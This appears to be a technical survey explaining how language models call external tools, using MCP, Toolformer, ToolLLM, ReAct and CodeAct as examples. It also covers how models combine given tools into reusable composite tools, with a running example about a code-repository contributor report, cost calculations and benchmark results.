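# How language models learn to use tools and combine them into new ones

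## What it means to combine tools into a new tool

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can't check today's weather, send an email or read a company's files. To do these things it needs tools, which are programs outside the model that it can run by writing a call to them. Usually people build the tools and the model only uses them. There is less research on whether a model can combine the tools it has into a new one, save it and use it again on later tasks.

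### Tools, calls and the agent loop

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. A function takes inputs and returns an output, so one tool's output can become another tool's input. The interface can connect to almost anything, including a calculator, a database, or another neural network. Some tools fetch information, some compute, and some change the world. Repeating a weather lookup is usually harmless, but running an email tool twice sends two emails.

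Suppose a software team gives a model three tools for the site where it keeps its code:

- `list_commits(repo, since)` returns the changes people have made to a project since a date, each with its author's ID.
- `get_user(user_id)` returns that person's name.
- `list_issues(repo, since)` returns the bug reports and requests people have opened since a date, each with the opener's ID.

These three tools are simplified but close to real ones. For example, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) publishes software that lets agents analyze commits and manage issues. All three are "given" tools, meaning that people supplied them, each with a fixed interface, before the task began.

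The model doesn't need to see the code inside `list_commits`. It works from a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and inputs:

```json
{
  "name": "list_commits",
  "description": "List commits to a repository since a date",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "repo":  { "type": "string" },
      "since": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
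    },
    "required": ["repo", "since"]
  }
}
```

A call is text in an agreed format that names the tool and gives its inputs, such as `list_commits("billing", "2026-11-01")`. The model writes it one token at a time, as it writes everything else (a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, and the unit by which cost is counted). Once the call is complete, the surrounding software runs the program and returns the result, and the model continues writing. In the basic pattern that Wang and colleagues describe, the result replaces the call in the sentence, so "It is check_weather()" becomes "It is sunny".

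A single tool call rarely finishes a job. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), splits an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompt, carries out the calls and keeps the loop going without a person steering it. Suppose someone asks the agent who has contributed to the billing project since November 1, and how much. The agent might call `list_commits`, read the author IDs, look each one up with `get_user`, call `list_issues` and then write its answer. The record of these calls and their results is called the trace.

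The harness also has to find out which tools exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this. Its specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes the host (the application that contains the model), the server (a service that offers tools) and the client (the part of the host that connects to the server). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the messages they exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the schemas of its tools. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server returns the result. If the tool fails, for example because a travel date was in the past, the result includes an error flag and a message that the model can use to correct its call.

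MCP is now widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of a new version in July 2026, puts downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month. The new version makes every request self-contained. If a server needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model passes back in the next call.

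MCP has one request for listing tools and another for calling them, but neither combines tools. The model has to do that itself, either step by step or in code it writes. Code has to specify exactly which field to read from a tool's output, but MCP requires a schema only for a tool's inputs and makes describing the output optional. A model working step by step can usually find the author's ID in a list of commits without knowing the field in advance.

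### Four things that go by the same names

Researchers use each of the terms "tool composition", "tool creation" and "skill learning" for at least four different things. The question about the billing project is enough to distinguish them.

In a *chain of calls*, the model makes each call itself and reads each result before going on, and only the trace is left when the task ends. If twelve people contributed, the chain takes fourteen calls: one for the commits, one for the issues and twelve for the names. Every result goes into the model's context, the text it can read as it works. Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillCraft*, a test of whether agents form and reuse combinations of tools, that this wastes tokens on copying intermediate results from call to call and can crowd out earlier information.

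The model can instead write a *single-task program*, one script that makes all fourteen calls. The harness runs it and returns only the final answer, so the raw lists of commits never enter the context. It then discards the script. CodeAct, an agent design in which the model acts by writing code, works this way. It writes new code for every task, as Chen and colleagues note, and builds up no stock of procedures.

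A *composite tool* is a program of the same sort, except that it has blanks where the project and the date were, a name and schema of its own, and a place in storage:

```python
def contributor_report(repo, since):
    rows = {}
    for c in list_commits(repo, since):
        r = rows.setdefault(c["author_id"], {"commits": 0, "issues": 0})
        r["commits"] += 1
    for i in list_issues(repo, since):
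        if i["author_id"] in rows:
            rows[i["author_id"]]["issues"] += 1
    return [{"name": get_user(uid)["name"], **r} for uid, r in rows.items()]
```

Next month the agent can answer the same question about another project with one call, `contributor_report("payments", "2026-12-01")`, without planning the steps again. But the function will also repeat any mistake in those steps. For example, `get_user` might return an error because a contributor has deleted their account. In a chain of separate calls, the model would see the error and probably skip that person. The code above doesn't handle that error, so the whole report will fail every time it comes up.

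The last kind is the *function written from scratch*, such as `median_gap(dates)`, which takes a list of dates and returns the typical number of days between them. The model can save this function with a name and a schema too, so nobody could tell from the outside how it was made. Like `contributor_report`, it is a self-made tool, but it calls no given tool. The model needs only some Python and arithmetic to write it, and can test it on dates it makes up. Writing `contributor_report` requires knowing how three outside programs behave, including what they return when something goes wrong, and the right answer depends on what is on the site that day.

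*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, counts six senses of the word "skill", including executable code, written lessons, packaged folders of instructions and small add-on sets of model weights. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to define the term more precisely by requiring four parts: a condition for when the skill applies, a policy for what to do, a test for when to stop and an interface for calling it. Most of the literature uses "skill" loosely to mean a saved procedure that an agent can reuse, stored as code, written instructions or both. A composite tool is a skill stored as code. A page of advice on how to write contributor reports is also a skill, but it isn't a composite tool because no program can run it.

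### Notation, and the older idea of library learning

Write *T* for the set of given tools and *L* for the library, the stored collection of tools or skills that later tasks can draw on. In the example, *T* = {`list_commits`, `get_user`, `list_issues`} and *L* starts out empty. A composite tool *c* is a program over *T* and *L* that calls at least one given tool or earlier composite tool, with ordinary code holding the calls together. Saving it enlarges the library:

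*L*ₖ₊₁ = *L*ₖ ∪ {*c*}

Because *c* may call members of *L*, composite tools can call other composite tools. For example, `team_digest(repos, since)` could run `contributor_report` on every project a team owns. If the given tools have depth 0, and a composite tool is one level deeper than the deepest tool it calls, then `contributor_report` has depth 1 and `team_digest` has depth 2. `median_gap` can also be added to *L*, but it isn't a composite tool.

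What belongs in *T* is a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues point out that what counts as a tool depends on what one takes as the model's basic actions, so some studies count a programming language's built-in functions as tools and others don't. For studying how tools are combined, it makes most sense to leave built-in functions and standard public packages out of *T*, because otherwise nearly every Python function would qualify as a composite tool.

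MCP also limits how *c* can join *L*. Under its July 2026 rules, a server's tool list must not change as a side effect of another request on the same connection, so a request to save `contributor_report` can't by itself add that tool to the list. A library that grows during a task fits these rules more easily if the model uses it through a few fixed tools, such as one that saves a skill and one that runs a saved skill by name, as in SkillCraft.

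The idea of growing *L* is older than tool-using language models. Computer scientists call it library learning, and a good example is the system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) presented in *DreamCoder*. DreamCoder begins with a small set of basic functions and, typically, 100 to 200 problems, many of them stated as a few examples of inputs with the right outputs. It then goes round a cycle. It searches for programs that solve the problems. It rewrites those programs to expose the pieces they share, and adds the most useful pieces to the library as new functions. And it trains a neural network, partly on problems it has invented from its own library, to guide the next search. The rule for what gets into the library is to make this total as small as possible:

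length(*L*) + Σₓ length(shortest rewriting of the solution to problem *x*, given *L*)

A new function is worth adding only if it shortens the solutions by more bits than it takes to write down. On problems about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that function to find the largest element. It used the resulting function to find the *n*th largest element, and used that one to sort. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned functions and 32 without them. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the 32-call version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% after.

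A library helps so much because it shortens the programs that the search has to find. The difficulty of the search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth, since every saved function is one more option to consider at every step. As an illustration, 32 steps with ten options each give 10³² possible programs, while five steps with thirty options each give about 24 million. The contents of the library matter too. In tests by Ellis and colleagues, DreamCoder solved more held-out problems (ones kept back from training) than versions that stored whole solutions without looking for shared pieces. Across domains, deeper libraries also went with more solved problems (a correlation of 0.79). However, DreamCoder could run candidate programs as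 often as needed, without the timeouts or fees that a website might impose.

### Which systems combine given tools

Language models can replace much of DreamCoder's search. A model trained on a lot of code can often write a plausible function directly, even in a general-purpose language like Python, which has far too many possible programs for blind search. Several well-known systems use this ability to build tools, though not all of the same kind. Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft and saves programs made of game actions. LATM, CREATOR and TroVE give a model reasoning, math or table problems and have it write functions that help solve them.

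| System | Setting | What a new tool's code mostly consists of | Does a later problem get the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Minecraft | Calls to given game actions, such as `placeItem` and `killMob` | Yes |
| SkillCraft | Web services and local files | Calls to given tools | Yes |
| LATM | Reasoning problems | Fresh Python | Yes, on problems of the same type |
| CREATOR | Math and table problems | Fresh Python | Mostly no; it makes tools problem by problem |
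| TroVE | Math and table problems | Fresh Python | Yes |

Much of the evidence people cite for models "combining tools" comes from LATM, CREATOR and TroVE. It is good evidence that a model can write a useful function and sometimes reuse it, but much weaker evidence about tools like `contributor_report`, because a function that adds up a table column never has to deal with a missing field, an expired identifier or a service that is down. Voyager and SkillCraft provide more relevant evidence, though Voyager's actions all belong to one game with fixed rules.

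The other main division in this literature is where the learning is stored. A fine-tuned approach uses further training to change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes. The training may use examples of good tool use, supplied by people, a larger model or the model itself, or it may use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. A tuning-free approach leaves the weights alone and works through prompts, stored files and program execution. A library is itself tuning-free, since adding `contributor_report` to *L* lets the agent do something new with the same weights. Anyone can open the tool's file, fix it, delete it or give it to a different model, none of which is easy with a change to the weights. But the model has to read about its saved tools whenever it might need them, and those tokens cost money each time, whereas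 training is mostly a one-time expense.

The two approaches can be combined, and some researchers train a model specifically to write and use a better library. The label "tuning-free" is also slightly overstated, because it means only that the experimenters did no training themselves. Many of the models they start from had already learned to write tool calls during their developers' training.

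## Teaching a model to call given tools

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token in a lot of text, very little of which contains tool calls. For example, someone who writes that 29% of participants passed a test doesn't mention using a calculator. So a model has to be shown what tool calls look like, either during training or in its prompt. In 2022 and 2023, researchers worked out the main ways to do this. Their models performed poorly by today's standards, but developers still build on their methods.

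### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model make most of its own training examples. They started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. For each tool they wrote a prompt with a few examples of calls inserted into sentences. The method then has four steps:

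1. The model reads an ordinary web text with the prompt in front of it. The software checks how likely the model is to start a call at each position, and at the likeliest positions the model writes several candidate calls.
2. The software runs every candidate and records the result as text.
3. A filter removes the calls that don't help the model predict what comes next in the text.
4. The researchers insert the remaining calls and their results into the original texts and fine-tune the model on them.

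The filter uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. The lower the probability it gave to the tokens that really came next, the higher the loss. For a call at position *i*, the loss is

*L*(*z*) = −Σₜ *w*ₜ · log *p*(*x*ᵢ₊ₜ | *z*, all earlier tokens), for *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *x*ᵢ₊ₜ is the token *t* places after position *i*, and *z* is any extra material in front of the text. The weights *w*ₜ are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a call only gets credit for helping with the words right behind it. The filter compares two losses:

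*L*⁺ = *L*(the call and its result)

*L*⁻ = the smaller of *L*(nothing) and *L*(the call without its result)

The filter keeps the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the researchers set. The comparison includes the call without its result because the call alone can help the model predict the text that follows. For example, a division suggests that a fraction or percentage is coming. The filter should measure only what the tool's answer adds.

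In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a call could go just before "29". The probabilities below are invented. To keep the sum short, we assume that "29" is one token and that the next four tokens are equally easy to predict in all three cases, so their terms cancel out.

| What the model has in front of the text | Probability of "29" | Weighted loss on "29" |
|---|---|---|
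| Nothing | 0.02 | ⅓ × 3.91 = 1.30 |
| `Calculator(400 / 1400)` without the result | 0.03 | ⅓ × 3.51 = 1.17 |
| `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and the result, 0.29 | 0.80 | ⅓ × 0.22 = 0.07 |

*L*⁻ is 1.17 and *L*⁺ is 0.07, so the call lowers the loss by about 1.1. It meets a threshold of 1 but not 2.

The real scores mostly make sense. A call that calculated 735 / 499 just before the text gave the answer scored 1.59. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", a call that pointlessly divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02. But a Wikipedia search for "fast train success", inserted into an advertising slogan, scored 0.92 even though it returned an article about a 1971 pop single.

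The filter needs no human judgment, but it only works for tools that supply information the text goes on to use. Calls to an email tool would rarely pass, since sending an email doesn't make the next sentence easier to predict. Step 2 would also send every email the model generated.

Toolformer did well for its size. On ASDiv, a set of math word problems, it got 40.4% right. The same model with its calls switched off got 14.8%, and GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, got 14.0%. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, Toolformer scored lower than GPT-3 (48.8% against 65.9%). Schick and colleagues attributed this to a simple search engine and to the model's inability to rephrase a search that had failed. By default, the model made a call on only 8.5% of the questions in another set, so the researchers let it start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most likely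 next tokens. The method is also wasteful. At a threshold of 1, it produced 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculator calls.

The biggest problem for combining tools, which Schick and colleagues point out themselves, is that the training data has no example in which one tool's output becomes another's input, because they sampled the calls for each tool independently. They also allowed only one call per text during testing. Some of their test questions asked about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. It would have been best to get the date from the calendar and then ask the question-answering system about that date, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of these questions. In the billing example, Toolformer could have learned to call `list_commits` or `get_user`, but not to pass an author's ID from one to the other.

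### ToolLLM: learning from whole sequences of calls

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on sequences of calls. Their tools came from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web APIs (interfaces through which one program can call another). They collected 53,190 APIs and kept 16,464 after removing the unreliable ones.

ChatGPT wrote nearly all the training data. The researchers showed it the documentation of a few APIs and three examples written by people, then asked it to write requests that someone might fulfill with those APIs. APIs picked at random were rarely related, so for requests that needed several providers, the researchers drew two to five providers from the same category or collection. This produced almost 200,000 requests.

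ChatGPT then had to find a sequence of calls that fulfilled each request. The usual approach was to follow a single chain of calls, but if an early call goes wrong, the model can get stuck repeating it. Qin and colleagues instead used a depth-first search, in which the model follows one chain until it reaches an answer or calls a special function for giving up. If it gives up, the software returns to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried there and prompts it to try something different.

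In the billing example, the agent might look for the project under the wrong name, get an empty list of commits and give up. The search would then take it back to the start to try another name, and would stop as soon as one path succeeded. A breadth-first search, which advances many paths at once, would have needed far more calls to ChatGPT.

With this search, ChatGPT passed 63.8% of the requests, compared with 35.3% on a single path and 44.5% with repeated single-path attempts at the same total cost. Going back changes what the model tries next, but it doesn't undo actions already taken on the abandoned path, such as sending an email.

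The researchers kept 126,486 successful solutions and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They called the result ToolLLaMA.

The documentation of 16,464 APIs doesn't fit in a prompt, so the researchers also trained a retriever, a small neural network that picks out the relevant ones. It turns the request and each API's documentation into lists of numbers and selects the APIs whose numbers are closest to the request's. The training data took little extra work because ChatGPT had already listed the APIs each request needed. The retriever scored 84.9 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 45.4 for a general-purpose model from OpenAI and 17.0 for keyword search.

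When all three models used the depth-first search, ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of the test requests, slightly more than ChatGPT (64.8%) and less than GPT-4 (71.1%). With the retriever choosing the APIs, it passed 67.3%. Two other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, trained only for conversation, passed none. ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools, presumably because it had learned to work from documentation. It passed 57% of new requests for tools it had trained on and 62% of requests for tools from categories it had never seen.

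These numbers were not very reliable. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 44.4% of calls to ToolLLM's APIs still worked within months of its release. Some services had disappeared and others now required authorization. The scoring was also flawed, because any request that an older version of ChatGPT judged unsolvable counted as a pass.

For the same 200 requests, the judge labeled 23 to 40 unsolvable when it reviewed single-path attempts and 54 to 68 when it reviewed depth-first searches. It marked only 16 to 22 answers correct under either method. So in those runs, most of the search's gain in pass rate came from the judge labeling more requests unsolvable.

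Guo and colleagues built a more stable version of the test. It uses a stored response if there is one, otherwise calls the real API, and if that fails, has GPT-4 make up a plausible response. They kept only the 765 of 1,100 requests that were judged solvable by a vote of three models, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The depth-first search still raised ChatGPT's score from 46.6% to 63.0%. But ToolLLaMA with the search reached only 46.6%, so it no longer matched ChatGPT, whose output it was trained on. A saved composite tool built on these APIs would also stop working if any service it depended on disappeared.

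*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model to call 1,645 machine-learning models from three public collections and to handle changes in their documentation. On the Torch Hub collection, the fine-tuned model wrote the right call 59% of the time from memory, against 39% for GPT-4, which named a nonexistent model in 37% of cases. When both received the correct page of documentation, Gorilla scored 67% and GPT-4 scored 66%. A version trained with documentation in its prompt could follow updates, for example by switching to a newer model when the page changed, but it got every call wrong without a page. Gorilla wrote only single calls, and the test compared their text with the correct call without running them.

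### Teaching through the prompt

The simplest method that needs no tuning is to put a tool's documentation in the prompt. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023) compared this with showing the model examples of the tool in use. On existing tests, documentation alone worked about as well as examples. On a new test with hundreds of tools, documentation alone did much better than examples alone. The language models could also use newly released image tools. Given only the documentation of several image models, they combined those models to do the same job as two newly released products. This is an early case of a language model combining given tools usefully, although the model didn't save the combination for later tasks.

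Documentation is often incomplete or wrong, so it helps to try out a tool first. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this. The system calls a tool with various inputs, uses the results to rewrite the documentation, and collects examples of calls that worked. It then uses the examples to check whether further rewriting helps. It needs no human-labeled data, and it improved results for both open and closed models. Trying out `get_user` this way might reveal that it returns an error for deleted accounts, which would have prevented the bug in `contributor_report`.

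ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known prompting method for tool use. The model alternates between making calls and writing "thoughts", which are notes to itself. After `list_commits` returns, for example, it might write that it has twelve author IDs and needs their names, and then make the first call to `get_user`. A thought has no effect outside the model, but it becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step. Formally, ReAct lets the agent choose from *A* ∪ *Λ* at every step, where *A* is the set of calls it can make and *Λ* is the set of all possible texts.

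Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, using one to six worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. An agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%. In a simulated online shop, PaLM bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time with ReAct and 30% without thoughts.

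Using tools didn't always help. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, while the same model reasoning without tools answered 29.4%. The researchers read samples of the failures. Without tools, 56% of failures involved made-up facts or reasoning. With ReAct, none did, but 23% came from searches that found nothing useful and 47% from reasoning errors, including repeating the same steps in a loop.

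Researchers also disagree about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with altered prompts, including on ALFWorld. The model's performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms affected the results. Neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the performance. So the ALFWorld scores are weak evidence that a prompt with a few examples teaches a general skill.

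### What each approach needs, and what breaks it

Prompting needs far less data than fine-tuning. A page of documentation or a few examples can be enough, while ToolLLM needed over 100,000 solutions and Toolformer had to process more than a million texts to get a few thousand useful calculator calls. But prompting works best with a large model. When Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights, it did worse than the three other prompting methods. After they fine-tuned these smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct traces, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-weight model. Fine-tuning can therefore be worthwhile when a small, cheap model will make the same sorts of calls many times.

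Whether a model can use a tool it didn't see in training depends on what it learned there. Toolformer learned five particular tools, and adding a sixth would mean generating new examples and training again. ToolLLaMA learned to read documentation, so it could use a new API once the API's description was in the prompt. This combines the two approaches, since the skill of reading documentation is in the weights and the facts about each tool are in the prompt. Most tool-using models now work this way.

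Changed interfaces are a harder test, because a trained model may follow its habits instead of the documentation. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to look up places and do calculations with a fixed set of tools. They trained one copy on examples and another with reinforcement learning, until both stopped improving. Then they gave some tools random names such as `Tool_2A3D`, renamed the field that holds a call's inputs, and made a tool that multiplied by 0.5 multiply by 0.1 instead. They also reversed the order in which some tools had to run. Each time, the prompt included the new descriptions.

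Both copies got worse. The one trained on examples relied too much on familiar names and on memorized sequences of calls. The one trained with reinforcement learning interpreted the descriptions better but often failed to identify tasks that had become impossible, which Lv and colleagues attribute to how it was rewarded in training. They propose adding renamed tools and faulty results to the training examples to make models more robust.

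One of their changes was to add a composite tool that did the work of a whole sequence of calls from training, to see whether the model would use it. An agent that sticks to a memorized sequence gets no benefit from a library of saved tools, however good they are.

### How developers train models to call tools now

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Each environment consists of tools, the data they use, some tasks and a program that checks the outcome. For example, an environment might simulate a shop with a database of orders, and the agent's task might be to refund a customer. The program then checks that the database contains exactly one refund of the right amount.

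In a common version called GRPO, which Lv and colleagues also used, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to how far each attempt is from the average. If two out of eight attempts succeed, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Because the reward depends on the final outcome, nobody has to supply a correct sequence of calls, and the model can learn to chain calls and recover from errors, neither of which Toolformer's training covered.

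According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other leading open models all show that synthetic data makes up the core of this training. The developers haven't released these datasets or described in detail how they made them.

The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) outlines how an AI agent built 1,827 environments, writing the tools, the tasks and a solution to each task. Each solution is a program that can call the tools and do logical operations but can't open the database directly, which guarantees that the task can be solved with the tools alone.

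Training on real services would be more realistic, but *BehaviorPilot* (2026) notes that fees, request limits and outages make collecting data from them slow and expensive. Another option is to have a language model simulate the tools. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, did this for some of their training data. A language model read a tool's documentation and the session history, checked that the call had the right inputs and then wrote a realistic result. This is cheap, but *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that such simulations can invent facts, contradict themselves and lose track of changes. For example, an email the agent deleted might reappear in the next search. A coded environment with a real database avoids these problems, but someone has to build it.

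Automation has made it much easier to build environments and tools in bulk. *EnvSched* (2026) lists several recent collections, including one with 1,000 environments whose tools use MCP. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to create and simulate tools, and released 73,883 of them. Training on these tools improved Qwen3 models on several tests, including some with real APIs, so at least some of what a model learns from made-up tools carries over to real ones. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) uses ordinary text, as Toolformer did, but extracts multi-step examples of tool use without starting from a fixed set of tools.

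It's harder to make artificial tasks that combine tools in realistic ways. Many systems choose the combinations at random or ask a language model which tools seem to belong together. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, took them from records of what agents had actually done, mostly with real tools. They looked at pairs of consecutive calls for three kinds of links:

- The second call uses a value that the first one returned, as when `get_user` takes an ID from `list_commits`.
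- The first call changes something that the second one reads or changes again.
- The first call fails, and the agent succeeds with a different tool.

The strength of a link is the share of times the second call came right after the first. If agents called `list_commits` 200 times and `get_user` came next 150 times, the link has a strength of 0.75. The researchers removed weak links and links where two calls just happened to contain the same common value, such as a limit of 10 results.

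They then generated tasks by following the links at random from tool to tool, running each call as they went. If a sequence ran to the end, they turned it into a written request with automatic checks, and kept the task only if the whole sequence worked again from the start. The tasks span multiple services because the links connect tools from different services.

Training on these tasks raised the average score of GLM-5.2, a large open model, from 44.6 to 56.6 across seven tests of long tool-use tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, improved from 23.0 to 41.0, and reinforcement learning raised its score further to 43.2. Links between tools worked clearly better when they came from real records than when a language model guessed them, which suggests it's hard to tell from descriptions alone which tools go together.

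Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Mastery*, tested two small models on 2,095 tools and built sequences of calls around the 1,204 that both models failed to use correctly. They then had a language model describe each sequence as if it were a single, more advanced tool, and write a request for that tool. The request states the goal but not the steps, so the model being trained has to work out which basic tools to call and in what order. This is close to inventing a composite tool, but its purpose was to produce harder exercises, and the trained model still works with the basic tools.

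### Scores on current tests

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is a widely used test of tool calling. Its third version includes single requests and longer conversations, some of which leave out a necessary function or piece of information to see whether the model notices. Hao and colleagues published these results from December 2025, in percent:

| Model | Single requests | Multi-turn conversations | Overall |
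|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 84.2 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 28.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.1 | 22.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after Hao and colleagues' training | 87.1 | 63.1 | 79.1 |

By then, models' scores on single requests differed little. Qwen3-4B has only 4 billion weights, but before any extra training it scored two points below Claude Opus 4.5. In longer conversations it scored 46 points lower. Even the best models did worse when information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% on ordinary conversations but 58% on those that left out a necessary input.

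After the extra training, the small model scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.2 overall. This is probably because the training tasks resembled the test, rather than because the small model is the better agent. However, Hao and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to the test's next version.

Newer tests use longer tasks that involve several services, and the scores are lower again. Across the seven tests Dong and colleagues used in November 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 48.9, while Claude Opus 5 scored about the same as their best model, which averaged 56.6. They also used their method to make an office automation test and a banking test harder, with more calls per task and more services to combine. The scores of seven leading models fell by up to 38.2 points on these versions.

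Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of making a mistake grows with the number of calls. If an agent gets each call right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a sequence of 30 calls only about 55% of the time.

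## Combining given tools in a program for a single task

A program written for a single task, such as one that makes all fourteen calls for the billing question, passes results between tools in variables, so the model reads only the answer. The agent has no new tool when the task ends, but the program can save a lot of tokens.

### Why separate calls use so many tokens

A language model remembers nothing between calls except what is in its context. After each call, the harness adds the result to the context, and the model goes through the whole context again to write the next call. If the prompt has *p* tokens and each of *k* calls adds *r* tokens, the total number of tokens the model reads is

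(*k* + 1)·*p* + *r*·*k*(*k* + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the reading.

Sometimes the model also has to copy out what it has read. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a blog post from November 2025, gives the example of attaching a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a sales record. The transcript enters the context as the first tool's result, and the model writes it out again as the second tool's input. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make copying mistakes.

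For the question about the billing project, suppose that:

- The question, instructions and three schemas take 600 tokens. Writing a program requires another 200, mainly to describe what each tool returns.
- `list_commits` returns 200 commits of 60 tokens each, and `list_issues` returns 100 issues of 80 tokens each.
- Each of the twelve `get_user` results takes 60 tokens.
- The model writes 40 tokens per call, 200 for a program and 200 for the final answer.
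- The program returns twelve rows of 20 tokens each.

The program is the body of `contributor_report` with the project and date filled in. Many models can write several calls in one turn, so a fair comparison should include an agent that requests both lists in one turn and all twelve names in the next.

| How the agent works | Model turns | Context before the final answer | Total tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
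|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 15 | 21,880 | 289,880 | 760 | 29¢ |
| Calls in batches | 3 | 21,880 | 43,160 | 760 | 17¢ |
| One program | 2 | 1,240 | 2,040 | 400 | 2¢ |

The costs use the launch prices in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) for the largest model in that family, which are $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. They account for caching, which cuts the price of text the model has already read by 90% but adds 25% to the price of new text. Running the program may cost extra.

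Most of the program's advantage over batches comes from the 20,000 tokens of commits and issues that the model never reads. On a project with five commits, the program would save little. The program also counts exactly, while a model reading 200 commits can miscount them. But the model can't notice anything odd in data it doesn't see. If an automated account made half the commits, a model reading the list might exclude that account, while the program would rank it as the top contributor.

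### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with CodeAct, in which the agent writes each action as Python code. The harness runs the code and shows the model the output or error message before the model writes the next piece. The agent can therefore combine several tool calls in one program and still change its plan between programs.

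Using 17 models, Wang and colleagues compared code with plain text and JSON, the structured format that most tool calls use. The first test required only single calls, so loops and variables couldn't help. For most models, code did as well as the other formats or better, which they attribute to the large amount of code in the models' training data.

The second test had 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance, and most of the tasks required several calls to several tools. Of the 17 models, 12 had their highest success rate when they used code. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code, compared with 7.7 with text.

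Weaker models gained less from using code. None of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and the best of them did slightly better with JSON than with code. Claude Instant, a small commercial model, dropped from 31.7% with JSON to 20.7% with code. The leading models now write code well, so this is mostly a problem for small models.

### Calling tools from code in products

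*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes how the internet company Cloudflare applied the idea to MCP. Its software turns a server's tools into a library in TypeScript, a common programming language, and the model writes code that uses the library. Varda and Pai found that agents could handle more tools this way, and more complicated ones. Their explanation, close to that of Wang and colleagues, is that models have probably seen a huge amount of real TypeScript but only a few contrived tool calls. By March 2026, Cloudflare had turned this on by default for its portals, which connect agents to several MCP servers at once (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026).

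Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains how a model can call a developer's own tools from a program. The model writes the program in Python, and it runs in an isolated container. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool, then continues with the result. The model receives only the program's final output.

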